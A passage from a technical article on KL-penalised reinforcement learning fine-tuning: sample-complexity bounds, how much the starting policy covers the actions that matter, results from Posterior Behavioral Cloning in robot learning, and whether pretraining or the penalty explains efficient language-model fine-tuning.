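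The algorithm uses about d²/(β · min(ε, β)) ratings, regardless of C. This bound again concerns penalised value, and reducing β along with ε would bring back the 1/ε² dependence. The number of generated responses is proportional to C and to the square of the number of ratings. With C at one million and 10,000 ratings, these two factors alone multiply to 10¹⁴, so the algorithm is efficient only in the theoretical sense that its computation grows polynomially.

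Exploring token by token can reduce the coverage factor that an algorithm depends on. If the optimum makes each of 20 tokens ten times as likely, the whole response becomes 10²⁰ times as likely, but the coverage factor for a single token is only 10. Foster and colleagues show that a token-by-token algorithm can depend on the smaller factor if the policy class can represent the optimum one token at a time. All these results assume that a policy's log-probabilities, relative to the base model, are weighted sums of fixed features. This describes a language model in which only the last layer changes.

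### A better starting policy with the same score

Two starting policies can perform equally well and still differ in how much reinforcement learning can improve them. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025) shows why this happens in robots that learn from demonstrations.

Suppose an expert chooses a certain action 5% of the time in some state, and there are ten demonstrations of that state. There is a 60% chance that none of them contains the action, in which case a policy that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. Under a KL penalty toward that policy, no reward could make the action worth taking. Even without a penalty, a learner that explores only by running the policy would never try it. The researchers prove that this can prevent fine-tuning from matching the expert.

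Adding the same amount of random noise in every state would cover the missing action but damage behaviour that the policy had already learned well. Posterior behavioural cloning adds more variety where the demonstrations leave more doubt. For a small set of A actions, it mixes the copied frequencies with

(times the action appears + 1) / (demonstrations of the state + A).

With five possible actions, this formula gives the missing action a probability of 1/15. The researchers prove that the mixture performs as well as ordinary cloning, up to a constant factor, and that it covers the expert's actions nearly as well as is possible at that level of performance.

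For real robot movements, they train many networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions differ in each state. They then add noise of that size to the demonstrated actions and train a policy on the result. Like the Gaussian-process reference described earlier, this policy's actions vary more where demonstrations are scarce.

The table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning method collected 2,000 trial runs in simulation and 100 on the real arm, learned from them which actions lead to success, and then chose the best of several actions sampled from the starting policy.

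| Task | Ordinary cloning: before | After | Posterior cloning: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 16 simulated kitchen tasks | 22.2% | 36.3% | 23.5% | 63.4% |
| Robomimic Lift, simulated | 71.0% | 68.1% | 69.7% | 81.3% |
| Robomimic Square, simulated | 17.9% | 54.4% | 18.1% | 56.8% |
| Real arm, pick up a banana | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Real arm, put corn in a pot | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

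On the Libero tasks, the two starting policies were almost equally successful before fine-tuning, but the posterior cloning policy improved about three times as much. With two other fine-tuning methods, it reached 75% success on some Robomimic tasks using about half as many samples as the other policy.

To test where the gain on the Lift task came from, Wagenmaker and colleagues also ran experiments that used ordinary cloning for one step and posterior cloning for the other. Success was 83% when ordinary cloning collected the trial runs and posterior cloning then proposed the actions, but 29% when the roles were swapped. The improvement therefore came mainly from better actions to choose from, rather than from more informative data.

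These experiments changed the starting policy and did not test a KL penalty, but they are good evidence that coverage can matter more than the starting policy's own score. Wagenmaker and colleagues discuss a concurrent paper on language models, *The Coverage Principle* (2025), which also finds that coverage predicts how well best-of-n sampling will work. Coverage alone does not guarantee efficient fine-tuning, though, and Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open what would.

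### Do small fine-tuning datasets show the penalty's efficiency?

Zhao and colleagues link their theory to the small datasets used to fine-tune language models, which they contrast with traditional deep reinforcement learning. Two of their examples are a 52-billion-parameter version of Claude and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which needed only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. They also cite open chatbots trained with DPO and similar methods on fewer than 100,000 samples.

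The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because these models also began with extensive pretraining. A model that already solves some problems only has to learn to do so more often, whereas a randomly initialised game-playing network has to discover useful behaviour first. Training steps are also a poor measure of sample size. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 scored responses per step uses a million rewards.

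Pretraining is the more convincing explanation. DAPO and other recipes work without a KL penalty, and removing it made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. When developers do use a penalty, it is often too weak for the fast rate to begin at any realistic accuracy.

The theory also predicts the same 1/(βε) rate for a uniform reference as for a pretrained one, apart from the extra samples that poor coverage requires early on. Yet when Ziegler and colleagues replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which amounts to using a uniform reference, the model produced gibberish. The pretrained reference's knowledge of language must therefore have mattered, since the penalty's curvature alone would not have supplied it. The robotics work on behaviour priors showed that a penalty can pass on a reference's knowledge even to a policy that doesn't start as a copy of it.

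An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the starting model and the penalty independently. Researchers could take checkpoints of one language model from different stages of pretraining and fine-tune each in separate runs with no penalty, a penalty toward a uniform policy, and a penalty toward the fully pretrained model. They would need to tune the learning rate and β separately for each combination, use a KL estimator with the correct gradient, and plot reward without the penalty on new prompts against the number of scored responses.

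If pretraining explains the efficiency, later checkpoints should need far fewer scored responses with or without a penalty. If the curvature of the penalised objective explains it, both penalties should help at every checkpoint. If the information in the reference matters most, only the penalty toward the pretrained model should help, and it should help early checkpoints more than late ones.
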